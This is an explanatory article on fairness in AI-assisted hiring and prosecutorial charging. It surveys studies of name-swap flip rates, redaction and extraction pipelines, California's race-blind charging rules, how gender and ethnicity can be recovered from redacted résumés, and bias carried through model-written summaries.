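The whole system's flip rate therefore cannot exceed the share of files whose form changes when the name changes. An auditor who compares the forms field by field can find errors too small to change a decision.

In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested this division of labor. They wrote 3,000 short cases in ten fields, including hiring, lending and criminal sentencing. Each case had two versions differing in one detail that should not matter. A third of the pairs changed a name or another demographic marker, such as "James Smith" to "Jamal Washington". Another third changed the prestige of a source or credential, and the rest changed the wording, for example from 95% survival to 5% mortality.

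When eleven models decided directly, the demographic swaps changed an average of 2.2% of decisions, the prestige swaps 5.8% and the wording swaps 5.0%. When Basu and Chakraborty changed only punctuation or replaced a word with a synonym, about 5% of decisions changed, so the demographic result is no higher than noise. On 200 pairs based on real criminal cases, demographic swaps changed 7.5% of GPT-5.2's decisions, but the confidence interval (4.6 to 12.0%) includes the noise level.

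Nine of the models then filled in a form, and a short program made the decision.

| Model | Flip rate, model decides | Flip rate, model extracts and rule decides |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.3% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5.7% | 4.1% |
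| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% | 6.2% |

The flip rate fell for seven of the nine models, but this is weak evidence about names. The figures combine all three kinds of swap, and the extractor still received the name. Part of the improvement may be a reduction in noise, since small variations in the model's reading often don't change a form with only a few possible values. The first column is also based on about 300 pairs per model, and the second on up to about 1,500.

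Results also varied by domain. In hiring, prestige swaps changed 10.9% of direct decisions, but no swap of any kind changed a decision made with the form. In university admissions, the form seems to have made decisions more sensitive to swaps. Prestige swaps changed 0.9% of direct decisions and 12.2% of decisions made with the form, while wording swaps changed 0% and 16.3%. Basu and Chakraborty do not discuss this increase. Form fields that call for judgment can't fully explain it, because the hiring form also asks how well the candidate fits the role.

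The paper's sample rule for loans shows how an error in extraction can change a decision. Good credit earns two points, stable employment and low debt earn one each, and the rule approves anyone with at least two points. An applicant with good credit, a stable job and medium debt scores three. If the extractor rates the same credit history "fair" when the applicant has a different name, the score drops to one and the rule rejects the application. Basu and Chakraborty think inconsistent extraction is probably why GPT-5.2 got worse.

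Masking the name before extraction would keep it from influencing the form, unless the masker missed it. The full chain for Booker therefore puts masking first.

| Step | What the next component receives | Proxies that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Drop fields | Applicant 4471, with the original letter and résumé | All of them, because the documents repeat the name and address |
| Mask text | "Economics degree from [college]"; "treasurer of a food pantry at [organization]"; "When I run payroll, the checks be right" | Dialect, job dates, the employment gap |
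| Rewrite text | "When I run payroll, the checks are regularly right"; the rest unchanged | Job dates, the employment gap |
| Extract facts | Payroll experience: 6 years. Relevant degree: yes. Software: Sage. Volunteer bookkeeping: yes | Years of experience, if past discrimination shortened her career |
| Score form | 17 points | The same |

The second row depends on the hospital's list including colleges and religious organizations, and on the masker finding them all. When the scorer receives only the form, the sole purpose of rewriting is to keep dialect from influencing the extractor. If the form records only plain facts, the hospital might skip rewriting and avoid the risk of changing what Booker said.

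### Permissions, memory and logs

All of this fails if the scorer can still access the original file. A language model that scores applications needs a separate conversation containing only the criteria and the form, because Christian and Mazor's redacted copies did not work when the original was also present.

Even in a separate conversation, a scorer that can use tools could look up applicant 4471 in the hospital's database. The hospital should therefore give the scorer an account without permission to open the document store, the applicant database or email. The server must enforce this restriction, since a model might not follow an instruction in the prompt.

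Memory can also reintroduce a proxy. Some systems save notes from one conversation for use in another, or search a store of past documents and add relevant passages to the prompt. If the extractor and the scorer share such a store, a retrieved passage can show the scorer Booker's name. The scorer should have no memory or a store that holds only forms.

Mohammadi and colleagues' sorter learns from the CVs that a reviewer labels as relevant or irrelevant. It deletes the resulting model after 60 idle minutes or at most eight hours, so nothing carries over to the next vacancy. Bias can still enter through the labels within a session. The reviewer uploads the original CVs, so a preference based on names could influence the labels, and the model could then learn that preference through the colleges that remain in the text.

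The hospital also needs a way to link applicant 4471 back to Keisha Booker. The intake service can assign each applicant a random number and keep the table that links numbers to names in a database that neither the scorer nor the recruiter can open. The number should not be derived from personal details. If it were a scrambled version of an email address, for example, someone could identify the applicant by running known addresses through the same formula.

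A log should record the exact text the scorer received, including instructions and retrieved passages, because a bug can make that text differ from what the system was designed to send. It should also record the model version, the time and the output. An auditor with the key can search the logged inputs for applicants' names to check whether any reached the scorer. The log can also serve as evidence if a regulator asks about a decision.

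The hospital eventually has to restore Booker's identity to invite her to an interview, verify her degree and confirm that she may work in the country. It can limit the effect on the decision by locking the scores and the shortlist first. The intake service would then release only shortlisted applicants' names, only to the staff who need them, and log each release. Anyone who changed a decision afterwards would have to record the reason.

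### Race-blind charging

Prosecutors already use this kind of procedure. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues tested their masking program at a large US district attorney's office. On the first workday after an arrest, before speaking to the police, a prosecutor read the redacted report and basic details such as the suspect's age and sex and the proposed charges. The prosecutor then recorded a preliminary decision. A day or two later, the same prosecutor reviewed the full file, including any photographs or video, and made the final decision. The prosecutor had to explain any change in writing.

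The prosecutor therefore learned the suspect's race before making the final decision. Recording a preliminary decision could reveal the influence of race and perhaps discourage it, but couldn't prevent it. The final decision differed from the preliminary one in 144 of 416 cases, or about 35%. Prosecutors dropped 95 cases they had first meant to charge and charged 49 they had meant to drop. New evidence could justify many of these changes, so their number alone is a poor measure of bias.

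Prosecutors eventually charged 57% of the cases that had a blind review and 52% of those that did not. After adjustment for differences between the cases, the odds of a charge with blind review were 0.9 times the odds without it, with a confidence interval of 0.6 to 1.4, so the pilot could have missed a sizable effect in either direction. The office was also a poor setting for detecting an effect, because its earlier charging decisions had shown little evidence of unequal treatment. The masking was incomplete too, since a model could predict whether a case involved a Black suspect somewhat better from the redacted reports than from the type of crime alone.

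Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) registered a much larger trial, also under the short title *Blind Justice*, and planned to randomize about 49,000 cases at five sites. It may be more conclusive, but the registry entry, last updated in December 2024, lists no results.

Prosecutors in Yolo County, California, also check the redaction as they work. According to Route Fifty's *Taking Race Out of Criminal Charges* (2021), they mark each report's redaction as good, or as bad if a name, neighborhood or other detail was left in. This helps to find recurring errors, but a prosecutor who marks a redaction as bad has already read the missed detail.

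### California's requirement

California has required prosecutors to use the two-stage review since January 1, 2025. The Commission on State Mandates' *Race-Blind Charging* (2026), an August decision on who must pay for the program, sets out the current duties. Offices must remove stated race or ethnicity, first and last names, and skin color from the police report's narrative. The pilot also masked neighborhoods, addresses and hair color, which the law does not require.

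Software or staff with no role in the charging decision must redact the file. A prosecutor who does not know the redacted facts then decides only whether to charge. The prosecutor chooses the specific charges after reading the full file. The office must document any change between the two decisions and the reason for it, and must explain why any case could not go through blind review. It may exempt ten categories of cases, including homicides, hate crimes, domestic violence, sex crimes, gang crimes and physical confrontations caught on video.

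Some offices mask more than the minimum. In Los Angeles County, an AI system also removes addresses, languages spoken and gang names, according to *Implementation of Race-Blind Charging*, a memo to the district attorney's staff (Katz, 2025). In the city of Sacramento, secretaries redact by hand, which takes them an average of 38 hours a month. Santa Clara County received its redaction software for free but estimated labor and vendor costs of about $2 million for the first fiscal year, partly to connect the software to the county's own systems. Sutter County, which pays a vendor for an AI service, put its costs for the same year at $39,160. The Commission decided unanimously that the state must reimburse local offices for the new duties.

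The redactor has to read the unmasked report, so it needs protection too. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Race-Blind Charging Guidelines for Prosecutors* (2024) tells offices to confirm, before using AI, that safeguards prevent unauthorized access to sensitive information. The San Bernardino County District Attorney built an in-house system after concluding that sending reports to an outside academic institution did not appear to comply with data-security law. The system began in January 2025 with one police agency, and only for cases in which the suspect was not in custody.

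## What can still be inferred once names and addresses are gone?

Language models and trained classifiers can often infer a person's gender or ethnicity from a résumé even after the name and address are removed. This doesn't show that a hiring model uses that information, and two similar studies from 2026 reached different conclusions about how much it affects decisions.

### Measuring recoverability

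Recoverability is how accurately someone can infer a protected attribute from a redacted file. Testers can ask a language model to guess the attribute, which shows what that model can infer without special training. They can also train a classifier on redacted files with known attributes and test it on new files, which reveals more of the information left in the text. Either result means little unless it is compared with chance accuracy, which is not always 50%.

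In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026), Alexander, Pal and colleagues took 8,992 letters for applicants to a US anesthesiology program, replaced the names with placeholders and changed every explicitly male word to its female counterpart. Models trained on these letters predicted the applicant's gender with up to 68% accuracy. But 69% of the letters were about men, so always guessing "male" would have been slightly more accurate.

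For this reason they gave more weight to the macro F1 score. F1 combines precision and recall for one gender:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the scores for women and men, so always answering "male" would score only 0.41. Alexander and colleagues conclude that gender could still be predicted better than chance, though the accuracy figure doesn't show it. Deleting the most predictive words and retraining the models lowered accuracy by at most 5.5%. Those words included "emotional" and "humanitarian", which were more common in letters about women.

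Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, used résumés from applicants to eight US technology firms. They matched men's and women's résumés into 174,000 pairs with the same degree and field and similar experience and skills, so that a classifier could not simply learn which jobs men and women tend to hold. They measured how well a classifier could recover gender using AUROC, which ranges from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect separation. It is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen man's résumé a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman's.

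| Removed from the résumé | Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word frequencies | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses and links | Word frequencies | 0.78 |
| Also gendered words such as "waitress" | Word frequencies | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Word frequencies | 0.75 |
| The same as the row above | BigBird, a language model for long documents | 0.82 |

The last two rows describe the same résumés and differ only in the classifier used. A recoverability figure is therefore a minimum, because a better classifier may recover more.

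Parasurama and Sedoc then deleted the words that BigBird relied on most. Its AUROC fell to 0.72 after 10,000 deletions and to 0.54 after 40,000. But they did not retrain BigBird on the shortened résumés, and a new classifier trained on them might have found other clues, as happened after Elazar and Goldberg's adversarial training. They could reduce AUROC to about 0.7 before a screening model became worse at predicting which applicants had received callbacks. Callback predictions are an imperfect measure of how much information about merit was lost, since biased recruiters may have made some of the callbacks.

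### Singapore: languages, activities and hobbies

*Small Changes, Big Impact*, by Tan, Khoo and colleagues, tested what language models infer from the details that redaction usually leaves. They collected 100 Singapore job descriptions and had a language model write one résumé for each. They made 40 variants of each résumé by adding a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The variants covered men and women from four groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian), with five sets of details for each combination of gender and group. With the 100 originals, this made 4,100 résumés.

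The models tested recovered both attributes nearly perfectly, with macro F1 ranging from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. The prompt told the model to act as a demography classifier and make its best guess from stereotypes. The details were also deliberately stereotypical, such as Mandarin with Chinese chess or Malay with the martial art silat. When 32 human volunteers saw all four kinds of detail, they never mistook one ethnicity for another, though they occasionally answered "cannot determine".

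To find out which details mattered, Tan and colleagues removed hobbies first, then volunteering, activities and finally languages. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash:

| Details left in the résumé | Gender, macro F1 | Ethnicity, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.980 | 0.972 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering | 0.861 | about 0.97–0.99 |
| Languages, activities | 0.774 | about 0.97–0.99 |
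| Languages only | 0.474 | about 0.97–0.99 |
| None | 0.472 | 0.130 |

Random guessing would score about 0.5 for gender and 0.25 for ethnicity, while always naming the same ethnicity would score 0.10. The languages line alone therefore revealed ethnicity but not gender, which the model inferred from activities, volunteering and hobbies. But the researchers always removed languages last, so the test can't show how well the other details would reveal ethnicity on their own.

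The study also measured hiring outcomes. In the first test, a model compared each variant with the original résumé, which had no such section, and the variant got 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. In the second, the model scored every résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers recorded how often each group reached the top score for a job. On average, the best- and worst-placed groups differed by 6.5 percentage points in the first test and 6.3 in the second. Both gaps rose to 7.2 points when the model had to give an explanation first. Chinese men most often ranked highest, while Malay and Indian candidates tended to rank lowest.

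The order of the eight groups was moderately to strongly consistent across the 18 models. Random differences would not produce that consistency, though they would produce some gap between the highest and lowest groups. The effect on scores was small. Without explanations, every group's average score was within about 2.3% of the model's overall average. The top-score test magnifies such differences, because it counts a résumé that scores 84 as a complete miss when another scores 85.

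### The same question with languages held constant

An employer can easily delete the languages line from a résumé. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) asked whether that would be enough to hide an applicant's ethnic background. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and gave all of them the same line, "English (Professional proficiency)". They varied only a passage about community involvement, activities and interests, which suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background through explicit, community-related or subtle cues. Each résumé had two versions for every combination of background and cue type, plus one with no ethnic cues, which made 20 × (1 + 5 × 3 × 2) = 620 résumés.

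When asked to guess the background, with "cannot determine" as an option, nine open-weight models identified the intended group 75.7% of the time on average. With explicit cues every model was always right, but with subtle cues accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69.0%. The lowest rate is below the 20% expected from random guessing among five groups, which can happen when a model declines to answer or keeps choosing the same group.

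The Singapore study showed that languages alone can reveal ethnicity, and Chen and Xiao show that other cues can too. Their average depends on the mixture of cues they chose, so an employer can't use it to estimate how many real applicants' ethnicity a model could infer. Whatever the average, a model can easily infer the ethnicity of an applicant who names an ethnic association.

Inferring candidates' ethnic background had almost no measurable effect on screening. Most of the models shortlisted every candidate, and any score difference between minority and Anglo candidates that the models shared was below 0.13 points out of 100. The models ranked ethnic groups differently, so opposite preferences could partly cancel out in that figure.

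### A false gap from forbidding ties

In the same study, Chen and Xiao found what looked like severe discrimination when they compared candidates without allowing ties. Minority candidates were selected at only 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates, less than half the ratio the four-fifths rule requires. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time, and the disparity disappeared.

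An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model must choose between 100 pairs of equally qualified candidates and picks the Anglo candidate 72 times. The ratio of the selection rates is 28 / 72 = 0.39. Now suppose the model may declare ties, does so for 94 pairs and splits the other six in the same proportion. If the employer advances both candidates after a tie, the ratio becomes

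(94 + 1.7) / (94 + 4.3) = 0.97

When a model is forced to choose one candidate, even a negligible preference determines the outcome, and irrelevant features can too. Chen and Xiao's models overwhelmingly chose whichever candidate came first. They also tended to choose a résumé with an additional section over the same résumé without one, and this preference was strongest when the section had no ethnic cues. An auditor could easily mistake a preference for fuller résumés for a preference between ethnic groups.

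However, Vohra and Ravikiran's audit showed that a tie between near-identical candidates is weak evidence of how a model treats less similar ones. And although the 0.39 ratio misstates how strongly the models prefer Anglo candidates, an employer who makes a model choose between two equal candidates could produce that disparity in practice.

### When a model uses what it could infer

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) uses a bank example to distinguish being able to infer race from using it. Two zip codes are mostly white and two are mostly Black, so anyone who sees an applicant's zip code can guess the applicant's race. If the bank lends only in the two white zip codes, it uses race by proxy. If it lends in one white and one Black zip code, perhaps because both are suburban, the zip code still reveals race, but the decision doesn't depend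 on race.

Datta and colleagues therefore say a system uses a proxy only if some step in its calculation is strongly associated with the protected attribute and changing the result of that step can change the decision. Equal approval rates don't rule out proxy use. A bank that favors white zip codes could hide that preference by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and would probably decline.

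Recoverability meets only the first requirement. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) likewise argues that, for medical scans, being able to read a patient's race from a model's internal representation is necessary but not sufficient to show that the model uses race.

An employer also should not always try to reduce recoverability to chance. In the hospital's pool of 200 applicants, 60 people in group A and 40 in group B had at least three years of payroll experience. Someone who knew only whether each applicant had that experience, and guessed "A" for those who did and "B" for those who didn't, would be right 60% of the time. The hospital could prevent this only by discarding the information about experience.

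Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, describe the cost of doing so. If a model's internal representation reveals nothing about group membership, the model must select both groups at equal rates. Its error rates e then satisfy

e_A + e_B ≥ |π_A − π_B|

where π is the share of each group that is truly qualified. If three years' experience were exactly what made someone qualified, the hospital's error rates would have to add up to at least 20 percentage points, and all the errors could fall on one group. On a census dataset about income, Parikh and colleagues removed most of the recoverable group information. The difference in selection rates fell from 0.40 to 0.04, but the difference in error rates between groups rose from 0.28 to 0.40.

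A paired audit can show that a cue matters to the decision, but not why. Tan and colleagues repeated their comparison on four models, using résumés that differed from the original only in the languages line. The Chinese version had the highest win rate in all four, and its lead over the lowest group ranged from 0.8 points for Mistral Small 3.2 to 13.3 for GPT-5 mini. None of the jobs required a particular language, but about three quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, so a model might treat Mandarin as useful for dealing with customers. GPT-5 mini also strongly preferred every group's version to the one with no languages line, which suggests that it valued languages as skills.

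Testers can separate these explanations by using several unrelated cues for the same group. If a language, a festival and a charity all shift the score in the same direction, a shared ethnic association is a more likely explanation than three separate skills. Testers with access to the model's activations can also remove the inferred attribute from them, as *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* did in its college test.

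### Why the two studies disagree about outcomes

| | Tan and colleagues | Chen and Xiao |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Vary with ethnicity | English for everyone |
| Original résumés | 100, with minor weaknesses | 20, meeting every mandatory requirement |
| Models | 10 proprietary, 8 open-weight | 9 open-weight, with 8 to 36 billion parameters |
| Main result on outcomes | 6 to 7 points between the best- and worst-placed groups | Under 0.13 points out of 100 in average score |

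Languages probably explain part of the difference, since they changed outcomes on their own in Singapore and could not do so in Sydney. The measures also differ, and a six-point gap in how often a group reaches the top score can come from very small differences in average score. Chen and Xiao also calculated top-score rates, but with only 20 original résumés, their estimates were too imprecise to confirm or rule out a gap of that size.

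Their candidates were also stronger, whereas the weaknesses in the Singapore résumés left more room for a small preference to matter.

The choice of models may also contribute. Qwen3-14B appears in both studies, and in Singapore its average gap of 3.9 points was the fourth smallest of the 18. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. The safest reading is that leftover cues have small effects on scores, but these effects can matter when an employer takes only the highest scorers.

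### Style and dialect

A tester can delete a hobby from a résumé without changing the rest, but can't remove a person's style of speaking or writing that way. In *Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025), 100 Indian job seekers and 100 from the UK and Ireland recorded answers to interview questions. The researchers transcribed the recordings, replaced names, cities and organizations with placeholders, and had GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5 rate the 194 usable transcripts on a five-point scale. Both models gave the Indian transcripts significantly lower ratings for hireability, overall impression and storytelling.

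Rao and colleagues then used regression to adjust for sentence length, vocabulary, readability, hedging and assertive words. The UK group still scored 0.44 points higher on hireability, 0.49 on overall impression and 0.83 on storytelling. The difference on self-promotion was 0.28.

This difference includes the effects of any factors the regression left out. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23, while half of the UK group was 30 or older and may have had more work experience to describe. The transcription software may also have made more mistakes with Indian accents, and no human recruiters rated the interviews for comparison. The study therefore shows that removing names doesn't stop a model from rating the two groups' transcripts differently, but it doesn't separate bias from a real difference in the answers.

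The researchers also put names suggesting different genders, castes and regions on 50 of the Indian transcripts. GPT-4o's ratings showed no robust effect, so an audit that varied only the names would have missed the larger gap.

Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, held the content constant instead. They wrote answers to 100 interview questions in two styles, one confident and one with hedges such as "I think" and "perhaps". Seven models gave the confident answers an average of 3.28 out of 5 and the hedged ones 2.61, about 20% lower. The paper reports a 25.6% difference, apparently because it divides by the hedged score.

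Hedging clearly affected the ratings, but it reveals little about gender. In research that Kharchenko and colleagues cite, women in job interviews used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.3. A penalty for hedging would therefore also affect many men, and the average rating gap between women and men would probably be much smaller than the gap between hedged and unhedged styles. In Chen and Xiao's résumés, by contrast, the explicit cues identified ethnicity every time but barely affected the scores.

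Dialect is more troubling because it can do both: the grammar that suggests Booker's race also tends to lower models' ratings.

Training has produced mixed results so far. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to give each tweet in African American English the rating it had given the standard English version. The gap in ratings between the two versions shrank for about half of the twelve traits when the model rated tweets separately, but grew for eight of them when it saw both versions together.

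Rewriting every letter in one style would remove differences in grammar, but it may not remove every trace of the writer. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that rewriting by language models made authors' traits harder to infer. The rewriting also shifted a classifier's guesses toward older, male and politically liberal authors, which is another reason to rewrite every letter, not just some.

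The hospital could check its rewriter with a design from *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), which tests whether a classifier can still detect a writer's native language after a language model has rewritten an academic abstract. The study used three rewriting prompts, from light proofreading to full improvement of fluency, and used different models to rewrite and classify each abstract. To test Booker's letter this way, the hospital would need a classifier trained on rewritten letters from applicants whose race it knows, but many employers keep that information separate from applications or never collect it.

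## Do summaries passed between components carry the attribute with them?

Summaries can carry the attribute if the component that writes them has seen it or its proxies. A language model that reads the name Keisha Booker may choose different words or facts because of it, and deleting the name from the finished summary does not undo those choices. Removing the proxies before the model writes prevents this, though the summary can still carry any clues redaction missed.

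### Why the order matters

A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, makes the difference precise. Let A be the protected attribute, R the redacted file and S the summary. Mutual information, written I(A; S), measures in bits how much S reveals about A. It is zero when S gives no help in guessing A, and it cannot exceed one bit when A has only two values. If the summarizer works from R alone, then

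I(A; S) ≤ I(A; R)

so the summary cannot reveal more about race than the redacted file does.

If the summarizer reads the full file F, including the name, and a program redacts the summary afterwards, the inequality guarantees only that I(A; S) ≤ I(A; F). That limit may be close to a full bit because F contains the name.

A small example shows what can slip through. The hospital receives equal numbers of applications from two groups, and the files are identical apart from the names. A summary written from the redacted files reveals nothing about the group. But a summarizer that sees the names might write "led payroll" for 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and "helped with payroll" for everyone else. Deleting the names leaves those verbs in place. Someone who guesses the group from the verb will be right 60% of the time, and the verb carries

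1 + 0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.03 bits

This is very little information about the group, but a scorer that values leadership would still give group A higher scores on average.

*Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) explains that the guarantee for redacting first holds only if there are no additional sources of information. Access to the applicant database or a shared memory would be such a source.

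The inequality also describes what an ideal guesser could work out, and real scorers are not ideal. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of decrypting a text, which adds no information in the mathematical sense but makes the text far more useful to a human reader. A summarizer can have a similar effect. If a redacted letter mentions Delta Sigma Theta and the summary calls it "a historically Black sorority", a scorer that did not recognize the name can now infer the applicant's probable race.

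### Traces of a deleted name

*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* comes close to a direct test of writing first and redacting later. The researchers paired each of 30 anonymous job-matching profiles with each of 40 names, so the profiles themselves carried no information about gender. The names were divided equally between men and women and between German and Turkish. Language models wrote a German résumé for each of the 1,200 combinations. The researchers then deleted the names and merged gendered word pairs such as "Kaufmann" and "Kauffrau" (salesman and saleswoman).

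A simple word-frequency classifier still identified the gender of the deleted name in 82.5% of GPT-4o-mini's résumés, 87.7% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's and 67% of Qwen3-8B's, where chance was 50%. The strongest clue was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini tended to use "Fachmann" and Gemini tended to use "Profi". The redaction program had merged "Fachmann" with "Fachfrau" but left "Fachkraft" separate. A longer list of synonyms would have removed that clue, but few people would think to include a gender-neutral word in a list of gendered terms.

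Ethnicity was much harder to recover, with accuracy between 50% and 57% across the models. The gender result may overstate the problem for summaries, because the prompt told the models to invent realistic details wherever a profile had gaps, and a summarizer that uses only what is in the file has less freedom to add details.

The same leak can happen before an application reaches the employer. If Booker gives a chatbot her name when asking it to write her cover letter, the name may influence the wording. The hospital can't undo that by redacting first, because the clue is already in the wording. The researchers suggest that applicants leave their names out of such prompts.

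Text written by people can also carry the attribute. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, studied nurses' notes from two US hospitals and deleted words that stated the patient's race. Classifiers could still tell Black patients from White ones, with an AUROC of 0.83 at one hospital and 0.78 at the other, where 0.5 is chance. A group of 42 physicians could not do so accurately from the same redacted notes, so human review is a poor test of what redacted text reveals.

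Much of this difference came from medical facts, such as higher rates of sickle cell anemia among Black patients, but some of it probably came from how the notes were written. Even among married women, the notes mentioned a husband more often for White patients, and they more often described Black patients as "very difficult" or "very demanding". In a simulation, models trained on the redacted notes reproduced existing biases in treatment decisions.

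### Nearly a million résumé summaries

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, examined summaries written for hiring. They built 5,118 artificial résumés from standard descriptions of job tasks and matched each with three real job postings. Every résumé appeared under eight names, one for each combination of four racial groups (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian) and two genders. Four models summarized each version twice, with different random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices. This made

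5,118 × 3 × 8 × 4 × 2 = 982,656 summaries

The models were GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, all small or old by late 2026. Each summary had three sentences of facts from the résumé and a fourth assessing how well the applicant's experience suited the job. The prompt told the models to refer to applicants as "they" and to avoid sensitive attributes. They largely complied. Of the summaries, 99.6% omitted the first name and none contained a surname or a gendered pronoun, so a program that redacts names would have found almost nothing to remove.

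The factual content barely changed with the name. The mix of analytical, managerial, technical and social tasks in the first three sentences shifted by less than two percentage points, and an automated fact-checker generally found that the résumé supported those sentences. The wording was less stable. Nghiem and colleagues measured the share of words that summaries under different names had in common, and compared it with the share for two runs under the same name. Changing the name reduced this overlap at least as much in the third factual sentence as in the evaluative one, so the wording of factual sentences can also vary with the name.

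For the evaluative sentence, they measured agency, meaning how far the text presents someone as acting on their own initiative. They set a cutoff that only 5% of the differences between same-name runs exceeded, then counted how often changing the name produced a larger difference. For GPT-4o-mini, this happened in at most 5.3% of cases for any pair of groups, hardly more than the baseline. For Gemma, it reached almost 10%. In one example, Llama credited an applicant for a chief executive's job with "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name (agency score 0.08) and with "staff management" under a Black man's (0.90). Most readers would probably see a much smaller difference between the two phrases.

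These shifts had no consistent direction. To test whether they affected decisions, Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and Gemma rate applicants' fit for the job from 1 to 10. Each model rated 5,000 sets of eight files identical except for the name. The input was the résumé with the name, the evaluative sentence alone, or the whole summary. The summaries came from Gemma, whose summaries had varied most.

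If k of the eight versions score at least 6, the share of name pairs with different outcomes is k(8 − k) / 28. For example, if six versions reach that score and two don't, 12 of the 28 pairs have different outcomes. The flip rate is the average of this share over all the sets.

| What the judge saw | Flip rate, GPT-4o-mini | Flip rate, Gemma | Sets with a gap of 2 points or more, GPT-4o-mini | Sets with a gap of 2 points or more, Gemma |
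|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé with name | 5.6% | 2.9% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Evaluative sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% | 14.0% | 20.6% |
| Whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% | 5.9% | 8.3% |

When GPT-4o-mini judged résumés, it rated Black and Hispanic women highest and White and Asian men lowest, but the name group explained only about 0.1% of the variation in scores. When it saw only the evaluative sentence, its fit ratings did not differ significantly between groups, and Gemma's differed only negligibly. An auditor who compared group averages would have concluded that the evaluative sentence had removed the bias, even though decisions differed between names more often than before.

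Adding the factual sentences brought the flip rates back down to 4.4%. The evaluation still had some influence. In the tenth of sets where agency varied most, GPT-4o-mini's scores for the whole summary differed by at least two points 15.2% of the time, compared with 7.2% when it read the résumés. Nghiem and colleagues did not test the three factual sentences on their own, which would have shown whether leaving out the evaluation helps.

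### How much of the instability comes from the name?

Summaries probably carry the attribute much less than the flip rates suggest. Between 72% and 88% of the sets with an extreme difference between names also had an extreme difference between two runs under the same name. If the two kinds of instability were unrelated, the overlap would have been about 20%, so changing the name mostly disturbed summaries that were already unstable. Some of the other 12 to 28% may also be noise, because each set had 28 pairs of names in which an extreme difference could appear, but only eight pairs of repeated runs. Nghiem and colleagues report no flip rate for repeated runs, so we can't tell how much of the 8.8% or 10.2% would have occurred without a change of name.

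They also did not compare two names from the same group. Any change to a prompt can alter a model's output, even a change from one White man's name to another's. Other researchers did make this comparison. They found fewer extreme differences between names of the same race than between names of different races, and concluded that the demographic contrast explained the gap. But the names within each racial group shared a surname, so the same-race pairs also differed in less text.

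Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, ran the missing control, swapping names within the same group, on models that rank résumés by similarity to a job posting. Changing a name to one from another group pushed about 32% of the top résumés out of the shortlist on average, and changing it to another name from the same group had a very similar effect. Summarizers may behave differently, but researchers need the same control before they can attribute a change in a summary to race.

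Seshadri and colleagues also had six models summarize résumés under Black and White, male and female names. They compared the summaries on reading ease, length, sentiment, subjectivity and attitude toward the applicant. Up to 20% of their statistical tests showed a significant difference by race, and at most 3% showed one by gender. They mistakenly describe the 20% as the share of candidates whom the summaries depict less favorably. It is the share of tests, each comparing averages over many résumés, so a tiny difference in either direction can count toward it.

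In the worst case for race, the résumés also differed in content. In one pair, Latoya Williams volunteered for Black Girls Code and Heather Williams for Girls Who Code, a difference that even an unbiased summary could mention.

To check that their measures matter to recruiters, Seshadri and colleagues showed six hiring professionals 200 pairs of summaries with deliberate differences, such as whether they included figures. Most of the professionals had a preference, and the automated measures detected the differences. This supports the measures, but it doesn't show whether the subtler changes caused by a name would influence a recruiter.

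Noise and bias need different remedies. If Booker loses an interview because of random wording in her summary, she has a reason to complain, but applicants of every race face the same risk. The hospital can reduce that risk by generating several summaries and averaging the scores, but averaging would not remove a consistent preference for one group.

### When the summary leaves facts out

The résumés in these experiments were short and orderly. With a longer record, a summarizer also has to choose which facts to keep. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, created matching male and female versions of 617 care records of older people in London, then had four models summarize them.

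Llama 3 showed no significant differences between the men's and women's summaries. Google's Gemma used physical health terms 4.7% more often and mental health terms 8% more often in the men's summaries than in the women's. It used the word "disabled" 19 times, 18 of them for men. In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "subsequent health complications".

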